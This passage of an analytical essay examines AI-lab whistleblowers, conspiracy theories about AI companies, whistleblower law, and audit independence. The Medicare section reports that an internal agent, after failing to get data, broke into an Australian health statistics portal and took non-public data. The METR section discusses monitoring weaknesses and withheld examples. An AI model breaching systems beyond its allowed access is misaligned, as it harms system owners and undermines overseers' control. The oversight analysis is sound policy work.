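The signers asked the labs for four commitments. The labs would stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and would create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. They would also support a culture of open criticism and not retaliate against staff who released confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. The signers explained that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, whereas many of the dangers that worried them were not yet regulated.

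The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* drew many more signatures than the 2024 letter and was far safer to sign. It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, the day it appeared, according to a copy of its signatory list. Of these, 267 (24 percent) were anonymous, compared with 46 percent in 2024. The count later passed 1,300, Nolan reports. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* names Dario Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark among the signers, so an Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with the company's leaders.

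In the open letter that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signers wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time". They asked for the tools to slow down, not for a slowdown that summer. The Decoder found that the comments signers left beside their names showed disagreement among them. It also reported that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organize the letter.

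The letter is weak evidence of any one signer's sincerity because signing required so little. It is better evidence that people at competing companies, including chief scientists, share a worry about losing control of AI. They said so together and in public, most of them by name, which leaves less for a theory of secret knowledge to explain. The letter doesn't measure how common the worry is, since people who don't share it had no reason to sign, and the companies employ far more than 1,300 people.

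### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The Australian government learned of this in September.

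Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister released to parliament. The breach happened early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in California). OpenAI's security team had documented it internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September.

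For up to the first 54 days of the 83-day delay, OpenAI may not have known what its agent had done, which would be a serious monitoring failure but not concealment. For at least the last 29 days, people at OpenAI knew and the Australian government didn't.

The company then sent its message to a mailbox meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. An outside researcher who notices a flaw in a government website would use the same address, and a security team might do so out of habit, but OpenAI was reporting a flaw that its own agent had exploited. In the email, OpenAI did say that its model had used the flaw to read program files and create a small test file. It also said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed personal information, and it offered a briefing. Agency staff first saw the message about 36 hours later.

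Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the way it gave notice unacceptable, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). OpenAI said its models had taken "actions we did not intend". A spokesperson said the company had notified the affected organizations and was helping them investigate, according to *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026). Neither statement explains the 29 days. OpenAI may have been slow to find the breach because it had to check billions of runs, and working out exactly what the agent had touched might account for some of the time after that.

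Slow lawyers and an overloaded security team could have caused this delay, and so could a decision to keep quiet. Internal messages between 12 August and 10 September would help show which it was, especially any that mention the share sale or the bad publicity from the Hugging Face attack. The email is some evidence against a plan to hide the breach permanently, because OpenAI told the Australians about a breach they had not noticed.

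The government also delayed sharing the news. Its departments took nine days after the email to inform the prime minister's office, and in the messages, officials worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. Albanese told the public on 24 September. Organizations often delay embarrassing announcements, so explaining such a delay doesn't require a theory about AI companies.

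### What METR saw and the public did not

In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing their own goals was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause it. METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

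METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. These examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A lab has a legitimate reason to withhold a detailed account of what its monitors miss, because publishing it would help anyone trying to get past them, possibly including a future model trained on the text. It also has a selfish reason, since the account is embarrassing. Both reasons would lead to the same redactions, so we can't tell from the redactions which one Anthropic acted on.

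Anthropic's decision to show METR the examples is more informative, because a company that wanted to hide the weakness from everyone would not have given them to an evaluator who could tell the public what they implied. METR described the implications without publishing the details. Outside reviewers could routinely do the same, reading a company's full report and stating whether the omissions make the company look better than it should. Readers would still depend on the company to give the reviewer everything relevant. METR was also not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

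### Suchir Balaji

The death of Suchir Balaji has led some people to make a much more serious accusation. Balaji worked at OpenAI for almost four years and left in August 2024. That October he told The New York Times that he thought the company had broken copyright law by training its models on other people's work. The Times was suing OpenAI, and in November the newspaper's lawyers named him in a court filing as someone who might have relevant documents. He died in San Francisco later that month, at 26.

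The police found no evidence of foul play, and the city's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide. The examiner's report became public in February 2025, along with a letter from city officials answering some of the family's questions. His parents reject the ruling and say that a private autopsy they commissioned contradicts it. They also argue that the police investigation was inadequate, and they sued the city for police records that they said it had wrongly withheld.

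Parents who want to know everything about how their son died can reasonably ask for the records, whatever those records contain, and they don't need a theory of what happened to do so. Other people have gone much further. Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI at the time, wrote publicly that the death did not seem like a suicide.

An allegation that someone killed Balaji to silence him needs its own evidence, and no public record shows that anyone agreed to harm him. His main argument was already public, in a national newspaper and in an essay on his website. Any documents he held could have mattered to the lawsuit, but the newspaper's lawyers could also seek documents from OpenAI itself. The timing of the court filing is a good reason to investigate carefully, but it is weak evidence of murder because the timing would be the same if the official finding is correct.

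The theory also requires more people to be wrong or dishonest as it grows, starting with the police and the medical examiner. Officials make mistakes, and an independent review of the full file could find one. Someone who suspects murder should be able to say which result of such a review would change their mind. Until there is evidence that the officials were wrong, their finding is the best supported, and accusing anyone of killing him is unwarranted.

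### Who the law protects

Insiders are less likely to speak out if they can be punished for it. The 2024 letter pointed out that American law mainly protects workers who report illegal conduct, and that most of what frightens AI researchers is legal.

California partly fixed this with Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, whose protections took effect in January 2026. The law bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The threshold for such a risk is the same as in Anthropic's draft bill. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem through it.

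These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They don't cover contractors, and they probably would not have covered Coxon, because he worked on pretraining. A covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but the law doesn't protect a post on X. California's general whistleblower law covers more workers, if they have reasonable cause to think someone broke a law.

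The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which is still a proposal, would fill several of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with supporters from both parties. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and would protect reports about a substantial and specific danger from AI even if the company had broken no law. Workers who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if it did not act in time, go to federal court. Employers couldn't use a contract to make workers give up those rights.

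The EU's AI Office opened a secure channel in November 2025 for anonymous reports of AI Act violations. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered such reports. The directive protects workers who go public more than Californian law does. They can speak to the press if the authorities fail to act within a set time, usually three months, or if they have good reason to believe that the danger is imminent. A researcher in San Francisco can use the European channel confidentially, but the EU can give her little help if her American employer finds out and fires her.

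No statute removes all the risks of speaking out. Many researchers in the United States hold work visas, and one who loses her job generally has 60 days to find a new sponsor or leave. Workers whose equity might make them rich next year also have a reason to wait. Securities law could help once the labs sell shares to the public. A company that misleads investors about safety may be breaking a law that the Securities and Exchange Commission enforces, and the commission pays people whose tips lead to large penalties. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) quotes Menin as saying that whistleblowers should be "protected, rewarded and heard". Menin invited current and former staff to come forward, in confidence if they preferred.

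### Haste, but no hidden plan

The insiders describe companies in a hurry. Coxon told the council that the labs work like start-ups that "Move fast, break things, fix them later", and Marks said they keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. In 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's long-term safety team, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". These accounts come from people at different companies, in different years, with different complaints, which makes the general picture more believable than any single account would.

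None of these people has described a secret agreement to invent the danger, or a shared expectation of collapse that leaders hide from the public. The closest is the researcher's story about Ilya Sutskever's bunker, but Sutskever mentioned the bunker to a room of new employees. Former staff had many chances to reveal worse. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth to keep his right to criticize OpenAI, so it would be odd for him to protect its most damaging secret.

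Their silence is strong evidence against a plot to fake safety research, which would involve many technical staff. It is hardly any evidence against a private understanding among three or four executives, which is consistent with Grimes's model. Coxon would not have been party to such an understanding, and neither would most of the 1,134 people who signed the July letter. Musk's SpaceXAI sent nobody to the New York hearing despite a subpoena, and Menin plans to go to court over it. She is right to pursue the company's testimony, but its refusal to appear doesn't show that it is hiding something, since a firm that merely dislikes city councils would be expected to refuse too.

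Coxon told Axios that Anthropic sometimes seemed to have "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China". Colleagues say this kind of thing to each other but rarely put it in a press release. If he is right, the staff fear both AI and the rivals they think they have to beat, and the fear of rivals is more convenient because it can help justify pushing ahead.

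## What conspiratorial claims do to oversight and to legitimate criticism

A plainly false accusation can help a company under suspicion. Its spokesperson can truthfully deny that anyone staged a resignation, and a reporter who spends the week on that denial doesn't ask who wrote the audit contract. Psychologists have tested whether conspiracy theories protect the people they accuse, but their participants read about Princess Diana, climate change and corrupt politicians rather than AI companies. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments were about AI, but they tested whether warnings of extinction distract people, not the effects of accusations of bad faith.

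### Giving up

A person who thinks hidden groups decide everything may see no point in voting. *The social consequences of conspiracism* (Jolley and Douglas, 2014) tested this on 168 students at a British university. Some read an article arguing that governments take part in secret plots, using examples such as Princess Diana's death and the 2005 London bombings. The others read an article that used the same examples to argue the opposite. All the students then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to vote, donate to a campaign or take part in politics in other ways over the next year.

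Those who read the conspiracy article averaged 2.67 and the others 3.20. The gap is a little under half a standard deviation, and the choice of article explained about 5 percent of the variation in the answers. The effect is small, but not trivial for a single article.

This experiment couldn't show whether the conspiracy article had discouraged people or the rebuttal had encouraged them, so Jolley and Douglas ran another with 191 students, some of whom read nothing. The conspiracy article now claimed that climate change was a hoax and that scientists were chasing funding. Its readers averaged 2.62 on political intentions, compared with 3.14 for students who read nothing and 3.17 for those who read a rebuttal, so the conspiracy article seems to have discouraged them. They were also less willing to reduce their carbon footprints.

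In both experiments, readers of the conspiracy article felt more powerless, and the statistical analysis suggested that this was why they withdrew. The groups did not differ measurably in mistrust, which might seem the more obvious explanation. Jolley and Douglas measured powerlessness without manipulating it, so the analysis can't prove that it caused the withdrawal. If it did, an accusation that comes with something readers can do about it might not have the same effect.

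The participants were students, most of them women, who stated their intentions minutes after reading, and nobody checked whether they later voted. Theories about government plots may also be unusually discouraging, because they implicate the institutions a citizen would normally ask for help. Someone who thinks senators are colluding with OpenAI, for example, has less reason to write to one about the company than someone who suspects OpenAI alone.

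Roland Imhoff, Lea Dieterle and Pia Lamberty (2021) asked people in Germany and the United States to imagine being convinced that powerful groups secretly ran the world. Participants expected that they would take less part in legal political activity, such as voting, and more in illegal and violent activity. What people imagine doing is weak evidence of what they would do, but the result is a reason not to assume that conspiracy theories only make people passive.

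### A few bad apples

Conspiracy theories may leave people more content with the way things are, even though they sound rebellious. Jolley, Douglas and Robbie Sutton tested this in *Blaming a Few Bad Apples to Save a Threatened Barrel* (2018). In one experiment, 159 people in Britain encountered a threat to the legitimacy of British society. Those who then read conspiracy theories were more satisfied with the social system than those who didn't. A further experiment with 109 people suggested that this was because readers of conspiracy theories blamed society's problems more on small groups and less on how society works.

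Effects found in samples this small often shrink when someone repeats the study with more people. Still, the same thing could happen with AI. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 because it did not think he had been candid. If he had not returned, his successor would have faced the same rivals and investors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the AI race, disaster can become likely even though every team wants to avoid it, so removing a villain would not help. People who blamed the whole problem on Altman's character might have thought his removal had solved it.

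It is still fair to blame individuals, because a few people make very large decisions at these companies. Greg Brockman's journal, for example, is a fair basis for criticizing him. But criticizing a person is not a substitute for asking what the next person in the job would do.

### The label "conspiracy theorist"

Wild accusations might also harm careful critics, because a company can put them in the same category as the accusers. In their classic paper *Dangerous Machinery* (2007), the sociologists Ginna Husting and Martin Orr studied how journalists and academics use the phrase "conspiracy theorist". They concluded that it lets a speaker avoid evidence about power or corruption by questioning whether the person who raised it is competent or reasonable.

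Husting and Orr's analysis of texts can show how writers use the label, but not whether it affects readers. Michael Wood tested its effect on readers in *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (2016). He asked 150 people to judge a list of claims, which he called "conspiracy theories" for some participants and "ideas" for others. The label made the claims no less believable. He then showed 802 people a news story about an invented political scandal, described either as "corruption allegations" or as "conspiracy theories", and again found no difference. Wood had expected one. Later work by Douglas, Jan-Willem van Prooijen and Sutton (2022) suggests that people mostly apply the label to claims they already disbelieve, which would explain why it changes few minds.

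Both sides could be right, because a label can silence someone without persuading the audience. Anthony Lantian and colleagues (2018) found that people who imagined defending a conspiracy theory expected others to think badly of them and exclude them. A researcher with a fair question about a lab's audits may keep quiet for the same reason, particularly if the people already asking about the lab also say that the whole industry is a psyop. Editors and officials also have to decide which questions deserve an answer, a decision Wood's participants did not face.

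President Trump's September posts show how flexible the label is, since he alleged a conspiracy against AI and threatened "Conspiracy Theorists" in the same series of posts. No one has measured whether far-fetched accusations against AI companies make the public or Congress less receptive to careful ones. Critics of AI mention this harm more readily than the other two suspected harms, but it has the least experimental support.

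### When exaggerated suspicion helps

Jolley and Douglas also note that conspiracy theories can have the opposite effect, by exposing gaps in official accounts, starting debates and pushing governments to be more open. Oliver Stone's 1991 film *JFK* is a good example. It blamed President Kennedy's murder on a plot reaching high into the US government, for which historians have found little support. Lisa Butler, Cheryl Koopman and Philip Zimbardo questioned cinemagoers and found that people who had just seen the film were less inclined to vote or donate to a campaign than people about to see it.

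The film also caused a public outcry over the files the government was still withholding. In 1992 Congress passed a law requiring agencies to release them, and millions of pages have since become public. A careful historian who simply thought the public should see the files could have asked for another decade without getting them.

Exaggeration sometimes works when moderation fails, and people who want AI companies to disclose more can't dismiss that. But disclosure did not settle the argument over the Kennedy assassination. In surveys that Jolley and Douglas cite, 29 percent of Americans believed in 1963 that Lee Harvey Oswald had acted alone, and by 2001 only 13 percent did. Kelsey Piper's reporting on OpenAI's exit agreements is a better model. She got results by publishing the company's own documents, without needing to allege a plot.

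### Distrust without resignation

In polls, Americans' distrust of AI companies goes along with support for regulation, which is not what we would expect if suspicion were making them give up. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59 percent of American adults had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 58 percent worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, far more than worried that it would go too far. A Gallup survey later that year found that 80 percent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. The Quinnipiac poll of September 2026 found similarly broad support for independent safety standards.

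These polls used different questions, so they don't show a trend. They also measure what people say they want, which people can report without giving anything up. In Pew's survey, 62 percent had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. That is a concern because the government is the obvious body to enforce AI rules, and the public distrusts it about as much as it distrusts the companies.

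The November elections don't look like resignation either. Voters rejected data centers almost everywhere they were on the ballot, and the industry's super PACs lost their biggest general-election bet. The results can't show how many people stayed home because they thought AI executives had already settled everything, but those who voted evidently thought some decisions were still theirs.

That same autumn, some of the industry's critics on the left dismissed the warnings as marketing, and the president dismissed them as a hoax. They agree on very little, but both gave their audiences a reason not to read a safety report. People who believe the developers are only advertising or faking see no need to find out whether an agent really broke into Hugging Face.

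Yet the hoax claim did not stop the White House from signing a voluntary accord on AI safety with six companies before the end of September. The administration opposed binding regulation of AI long before the president called the danger a hoax, and that opposition is a simpler explanation than his disbelief for why the accord is voluntary.

### The attack on Altman's home

In April 2026 someone attacked Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement, alleges that at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April a man threw a lit firebomb at two neighboring houses Altman owns, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. It also alleges that at about 5 a.m. he struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama,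 a 20-year-old from Texas.

Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. State prosecutors added charges including two counts for the attempted murders of Altman and a security guard, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He pleaded not guilty. On 8 July, a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

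The evidence of a link to beliefs about AI is a three-part document police found on him, which, according to Villalobos, he apparently wrote. It opposed AI and AI company executives, listed names and addresses, and called on others to commit crimes. One part, on AI's risk to humanity, was titled "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction".

The complaint therefore connects the attack to a fear of extinction. It doesn't describe any belief that AI leaders have a secret plan, and it doesn't name a group or publication that influenced him. If his lawyer is right about the psychosis, the fear may explain his choice of target better than his decision to attack. Prosecutors said they would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal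 Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026).

*Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were trying to identify a young woman who had called the suspect's hotel to ask for a late checkout, because they thought she might have helped him. That was worth following up, but the call is not evidence of an organized campaign.

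Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two people near Altman's house over a possible gunshot there, on suspicion of negligently firing a gun. Many people remember this as a second attack, but the case for calling it one is based on where and when it happened. The headline of the Washington Examiner's *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO’s home after last attack* (2026) presented it as another attack on Altman, though the article noted that police had mentioned neither him nor a motive. According to *Two arrested in possible shooting near OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said there was no indication that anyone had targeted the house.

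The firebombing is a good reason to be careful about accusing named people of knowingly planning mass death, because anyone who believed that literally might think almost anything was justified to stop them. It would be unfair to hold everyone who warns of extinction responsible for the attack. More than a thousand employees of AI companies share some version of that worry, and they responded by signing a letter.

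### Rules that work whether or not leaders are sincere

Dave Karpf thinks Dario Amodei means what he writes about the danger of AI but still shouldn't set the pace of its development. In his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest are not aligned and can't be, however good his character. Karpf wants "the adversarial force of government regulation". He expects that if the law made companies liable for their products hacking websites, and the government strictly enforced it, they would slow down on their own to avoid ruinous fines.

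Penalties have the great advantage that nobody has to read a chief executive's mind. A fine deters a company that is weighing costs when

chance of getting caught × fine > what the company gains by breaking the rule

Suppose a lab would gain $200 million by skipping a safety check and releasing its model early. If it has a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the fine must exceed $2 billion to deter it. If inspectors inside the company raise that chance to 50 percent, a fine of just over $400 million is enough. The calculation is the same whether the chief executive worries about AI or thinks the worry is unfounded. It also shows why inspectors and penalties work better together.

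Current fines are far below those amounts. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act caps fines at $1 million per violation, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in every ten and a half minutes.

Incident reporting can also make motives matter less. The Californian law requires developers to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. After the Medicare breach, outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI was slow to inform Australia because it was hiding the breach or because its lawyers were slow. With a fixed deadline, they could tell whether the company was late without knowing why. But the Californian rule would probably not have covered that breach, because its definition of an incident centers on death,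 injury and catastrophic risk. A better rule would cover any break-in by a company's own agent.

Karpf's remedy does have a gap. Liability works after the harm, when people are left to sue and to pay. That is fine for hacked websites, but it can't deter a company from taking a small chance of killing everyone, because no court would be left to hold it liable. For that danger, a government needs the power to act beforehand, which Amodei has been asking for. In June 2026 he wrote that the release of models that fail high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

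### Amodei's November proposals

The legislation Amodei outlined in November has five elements: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the most advanced development. He wrote that Anthropic had taken voluntary first steps toward each and had begun working with embedded evaluators.

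He also wrote that Anthropic believes it is possible to build AI safely, and promised that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He may well mean it, but the promise depends on Anthropic's own judgment of the evidence, at a moment when stopping would mean giving up more than almost any company ever has voluntarily. Even an honest person would be a poor judge in those circumstances, which is when an outsider with the power to order a halt would be most useful.

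Karpf complained in September that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, which already does the testing and auditing he wants to require of others. The complaint has some merit, but any company that adopts a good practice early will gain when the law makes its rivals adopt it too, so the advantage doesn't show that the practice is bad. The complaint also fits the November list less well, because a speed limit would most constrain whichever company is ahead, and Karpf himself thinks Anthropic is winning. Whether the limit really constrained Anthropic would depend on the details, which a lab shouldn't write.

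Few people outside Anthropic seem to have welcomed the proposals. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a post on the site of the conservative magazine National Review, Terry (2026) describes their reception as chilly and emphasizes that Amodei was asking the government to impose his own regulations on all his competitors. This suspicion is reasonable, since Amodei does have an interest. A legislator who shares it could still give the five headings to staff who have never worked for a lab and ask for a bill that Anthropic would find uncomfortable.

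### The White House deadlines

On 3 December 2026, officials from President Trump's AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had all signed the September accord, and the White House announced dates for some of its commitments. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company agreed to do | By when |
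|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt basic internal rules for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Aim for an independent board committee to meet and check compliance | End of January 2027 |

The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This seems to be a response to the summer's break-ins, and it shows that an administration whose leader called the danger a hoax can still ask companies to guard against a specific part of it.

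The commitments are voluntary, and Stan points out that they set no date for the auditors to finish their work. A company could hire an auditor on New Year's Eve and keep its promise even if the auditor never completes a report. The last commitment is weaker still, because a company that promised only to "aim" for a meeting hasn't broken its word if the meeting never happens. But the deadlines are public, so on 1 January reporters or anyone else can ask each company for the name of its auditor.

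### Who pays and appoints the checkers

Karpf compares evaluators who depend on the labs to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books until the energy company collapsed in 2001. Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Even without a conspiracy, its accountants had a reason to avoid a difficult audit, which might have lost the firm one of its best clients.

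Karpf also doubts that evaluators could stay independent while working in Anthropic's offices. He has seen the company advertise entry-level jobs paying around $400,000. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the people beside them earn, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic eventually. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from Anthropic investors. He cites the blogger SE Gyges, who argues that METR, the evaluator Amodei named as an example, has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke.

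METR's record is better than this suggests. It has long said that it takes no payment from labs for evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Its October review of Anthropic's risk report was also openly critical, which one would not expect from a captured auditor. But Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic gave METR access and could presumably withdraw it, and nothing guarantees that the next evaluator will be as blunt.

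In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how much it matters how auditors are appointed. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to commission yearly pollution audits, and each chose and paid its own auditor. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

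The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of who pays the auditor. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also much easier than measuring whether an AI model will pursue its own goals. Still, it is the best evidence on the question, and it suggests that the usual arrangement can fail almost completely without any coordinated plot, because each auditor has a private reason to please the client.

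Most of the proposals for AI leave the choice with the company:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | The company |
| Anthropic's policy framework | The company | Not fixed by the requirement to engage an evaluator |
| Company accounts in the US since 2002 | A committee of the board, not the managers | The company |
| Federal supervision of national banks | The government | The banks, through compulsory fees |
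| Gujarat experiment | The researchers, at random | A central fund |

The second row refers to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which recommends that developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Banks are the most instructive case because they pay for their own supervisors but can't pick them, dismiss them or refuse to pay. So oversight can still work when AI companies fund it, as long as they can't use the money to choose a friendlier auditor.

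The government could also employ the inspectors itself. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that works on testing AI models. That would pay for 210 people at $400,000 each, with nothing left for computers or rent. It is still a small amount for the government of a country where one lab takes in that much about every 15 hours. One risk is that an administration could use public inspectors to punish a company it disliked, as Anthropic's experience suggests. Fixed terms and published findings would help, because they make it harder for the company or the White House to quietly remove an inconvenient inspector.

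### Rewriting an accusation

Suppose someone posts this in January 2027: "The AI companies and the White House have rigged the safety audits so that the public will stop asking questions." Many real posts resemble this one. A reporter can do nothing with the claim as it stands, because it accuses six companies and a government of a joint plan, and anyone who defends the audits can be added to the list of plotters.

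The claim that an audit is rigged also contains a reasonable worry. Somebody could rig an audit by picking an auditor who depends on their business, keeping the power to fire it, restricting what it sees, or changing its report. Each would leave a trace in a contract, an invoice or a draft.

The next step is to narrow the claim from six companies to one, because evidence about OpenAI's contract is not evidence about Google's. If all six turn out to have the same weak clause, the most likely reason is that their lawyers copied it from one another. Showing that there was a joint plan would require separate evidence, such as messages in which the companies agreed on the clause before the December meeting.

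Then drop the purpose. Whether the company wants the public to stop asking questions is a claim about motive, and the audit is equally worthless if management weakened it out of haste. The companies had only 28 days between the announcement and the deadline for hiring an auditor, so haste is a serious rival explanation. What remains is something like this:

> The managers of this company chose its safety auditor, can end the contract without giving a reason, and can remove findings before the board's independent committee reads the report.

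A journalist can ask the company and the auditor about each part of that claim, and report their answers or their refusal to answer. A legislator can request the contract and the auditor's draft, and compare the draft with the version the committee received. If the company declines, a congressional committee can subpoena both documents. A refusal would be a reason to press harder, but it wouldn't prove the claim, since companies often keep contracts confidential.

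The person who wrote the post should also say in advance what would prove them wrong, such as a contract in which the board committee appoints the auditor for a fixed term and the auditor may publish its findings without the company's approval. If the contract has these terms, the accusation fails and the public learns that one company's audit is better than expected. Otherwise, the legislator knows which three clauses to change.
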